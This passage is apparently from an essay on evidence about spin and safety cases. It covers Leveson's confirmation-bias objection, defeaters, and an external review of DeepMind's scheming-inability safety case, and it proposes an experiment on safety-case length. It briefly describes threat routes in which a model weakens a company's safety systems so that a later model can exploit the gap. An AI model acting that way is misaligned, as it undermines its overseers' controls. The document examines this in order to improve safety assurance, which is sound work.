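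Much of that gap may have arisen because the slanted abstract left out the plain one's statement that there was no statistically significant difference. It gave the same numbers, but readers had to interpret them for themselves. It also added favourable results for women and for patients who took their medicine regularly.

Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019) tested patients and carers in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news*. Slanted news stories raised their ratings of the treatments by 1.7 to 2.3 points. This effect was larger than the one in the clinicians' trial, which fits the idea that expertise protects readers but does not prove it, because the stories and questions differed.

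Clear reporting of the main result may protect readers from overstated conclusions more than expertise does. In an experiment with 622 Japanese primary care doctors, every abstract stated the main outcome clearly. Overstated conclusions raised the doctors' ratings of the treatment by only 0.07 points, a difference well within chance, and the doctors judged those conclusions less valid.

Peer reviewers do not reliably remove slanted wording before publication. *The presence of spin in systematic reviews focused on diabetic neuropathy* cites a study in which reviewers failed to identify slanted wording in nearly 80% of the articles they examined, and 15% of reviewers asked authors to add it. There is less evidence about how such wording affects decisions. *'Spin' in published biomedical literature* reviewed the research in 2017 and found that only two of 35 reports had examined its effect on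 readers.

One of the two studies compared articles about antidepressants for anxiety with the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews of the same trials. Slanted articles described three of the 16 trials without a positive result, and the agency had judged all three trials questionable or negative. This mainly supports giving reviewers the data, since the agency had not relied on the journal articles.

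### Leveson's objection

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that people who write safety cases set out to show that a system is safe, and so will look for evidence that it is. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour whatever supports an existing belief. She wanted engineers and reviewers to try to show that the system is unsafe.

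If she is right, shorter and plainer documents would not solve the main problem, because a biased author can write a short, clear case that omits whatever they never looked for. The Nimrod safety case is a good example of such bias, because its authors already believed the aircraft was safe. But an accident inquiry cannot show how often such bias leads to error, and the experiments on slanted summaries studied readers, so they do not test her claim about authors.

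Supporters of safety cases concede much of this. Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases at the University of York, reject some criticisms, such as the idea that engineers write these cases only at the end of development, but they call the risk of confirmation bias credible. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) goes further, describing writing a safety case as "an example of motivated reasoning" and predicting overconfidence, groupthink and deference to authority among AI developers.

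Its remedy is to make the positive argument and then search for "defeaters", which are reasons a claim or its evidence might fail. One defeater in its example is that evaluators under pressure may bias the tasks they set. If a drone's safety case claims that it can fly in the current wind, a defeater might be unexpected turbulence higher up.

Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 practitioners for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* The practitioners most often relied on peer review, defeaters and checklists, and complained of extra work and inadequate guidance. The researchers recruited them through their own professional networks, so the sample probably over-represents people who know the current methods.

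Supporters disagree about how much confidence a developer earns by answering a defeater. Some think an answer only restores the confidence people had before anyone raised the doubt. Others think finding and answering doubts should increase confidence, which some engineers record as a score such as 18 out of 20. The second view is easy to exploit, because a developer could list twenty trivial doubts, answer them all and report a perfect score. Reviewers would do better to read the unanswered doubts and ignore the total.

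*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record for each doubt. The record lists who raised the doubt and their expertise, the part of the system it affects, the reasons for accepting or dismissing it, and the risk that remains after any fix. Keeping dismissed doubts is especially useful because a later reviewer can reopen one that the developer rejected too quickly. Gohar and colleagues developed the card from 46 papers and tried it on two examples, but have not tested whether reviewers find more flaws with it.

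The defenders' reply is much stronger when someone other than the developer raises the doubts. An author who is biased in choosing evidence is likely to be biased in choosing objections too, and will tend to think of ones that already have an answer.

### How the DeepMind reviewers applied her advice

The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case did try to show that the system was unsafe. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* cites Leveson for a narrower tool, the "control structure", a map of who or what controls a system and what feedback they get. The reviewers recommend that developers supply one so that outsiders can see which controls must work. When they attacked the argument, they drew more on the Assurance 2.0 method than on Leveson, but their attacks closely fit her advice.

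They worked out for themselves how an internally deployed model could cause severe harm. In some of their routes, a current model, or staff who relied on it too heavily, would first weaken the company's safety systems, and a later model would then exploit the weakness. They also concluded that ordinary unreliability could cause severe harm without any scheming.

Two reviewers then checked every element of DeepMind's argument for reasons it might fail, each taking one branch and afterwards criticising the other's work. The team also brainstormed arguments against DeepMind's case and developed the three most promising into structured counter-cases. A counter-case is useful because it requires someone to make the opposite conclusion as convincing as possible.

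The team credits the structured Assurance 2.0 method with bringing out important concerns, but no second team reviewed the same case in the ordinary way, so there is no way to tell how many of those concerns ordinary reviewers would also have found. The reviewers reported that the two people who did a formal exercise in weighing the evidence thought it a useful discipline, but that its outputs were "not directly useful".

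### Whether safety cases work at all

Habli and colleagues found the evidence for the value of safety cases poor. The main study they cite, a 2017 review for NASA by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners about their own experience. Other reports describe large projects that used safety cases successfully, such as the Channel Tunnel, but Habli and colleagues regard these reports as little more than detailed anecdotes. Practitioners' approval shows that engineers value safety cases, but they could also value a method that makes them overconfident.

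The weak evidence for safety cases does not show that they fail. Few companies publish them, and none wants to pay for the same assurance work twice for comparison. The evidence for the rival approach, detailed prescriptive standards, is not much stronger. Graydon and Holloway write in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software "work", or even what that would mean.

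According to Diemert and colleagues, Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce the published examples of several numerical methods for rating confidence in a safety case and mostly failed, or got implausible results. A precise-looking confidence score is therefore a poor reason to read the rest of a safety case less carefully.

Habli and colleagues outline a better study that would compare three ways of assuring aircraft software: a structured safety case, a detailed hazard log, and the development records that aviation standards already require. Researchers would measure how well engineers understood the ways the software could fail, and count safety events over five years of operation. A clearer argument might make little difference for a familiar braking system but matter for software that taxis an aircraft without a pilot. Habli and colleagues are unsure whether industry would pay for such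 a study. Safety events are also rare, so even five years might yield too few to show a difference.

### An experiment on length

Counting the flaws that reviewers find would give an answer much sooner. Organisers would have to plant the flaws, because nobody knows how many a real safety case contains. They could put nine serious flaws in a 10,000-word case for an AI model, and write a 30,000-word version with the same argument and flaws plus the material that developers usually add, such as background, repeated passages and minor hazards.

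They would randomly divide the reviewers into three groups:

| Group | Version | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 words | One day |
| B | 30,000 words | One day |
| C | 30,000 words | Three days |

At the careful pace of 60 words a minute, group B would need more than eight hours to read its version once. If group B found fewer flaws than group A but group C did not, the problem would be time, and a minimum review period that increased with length would solve it. If group C also found fewer flaws than group A, there would be a strong case for limiting the length of the argument.

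To be fair to long documents, the design should also include some flaws, perhaps three of the nine, that are visible only in the detailed descriptions of the tests. Group A would get those descriptions in a separate linked file, as in a layered safety case, and the organisers could record how many reviewers opened it. If few did, and group A missed those three flaws, page limits would look much less attractive.

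The number of major errors each BMJ reviewer found had a standard deviation of about 1.9. With the same spread, an experiment would need about 57 reviewers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one flaw. Three groups would require 171 people and 285 working days, between three and four times the effort of the DeepMind review. A government institute or a group of developers could afford this, but recruiting enough qualified people might be harder than paying them.

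The same reviewers could test Leveson's advice with little extra work. In each group, half would judge whether the safety case was adequate, and half would try to show that the model was unsafe. The experiment would probably detect a difference of about 0.8 flaws between the two instructions. It should also count false alarms, because reviewers looking for danger may report flaws that are not there.

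The effect of slanted wording needs a separate test. Organisers would need about 250 people per version to detect an effect as small as the one among the cancer clinicians. Each person would read only a summary of a few pages, so the test could take less than an hour.

The organisers should register all their choices in advance, including what counts as finding a flaw. Reviewers could use their usual AI reading tools, provided they recorded which ones. The results would still need careful interpretation, because volunteers who know they are in an experiment may read more closely than staff with a release date to meet, and a real reviewer can ask the developer questions. A 30,000-word case is also far shorter than Anthropic's longest system cards, so a small effect in this experiment would not rule out a large one at 300 pages.
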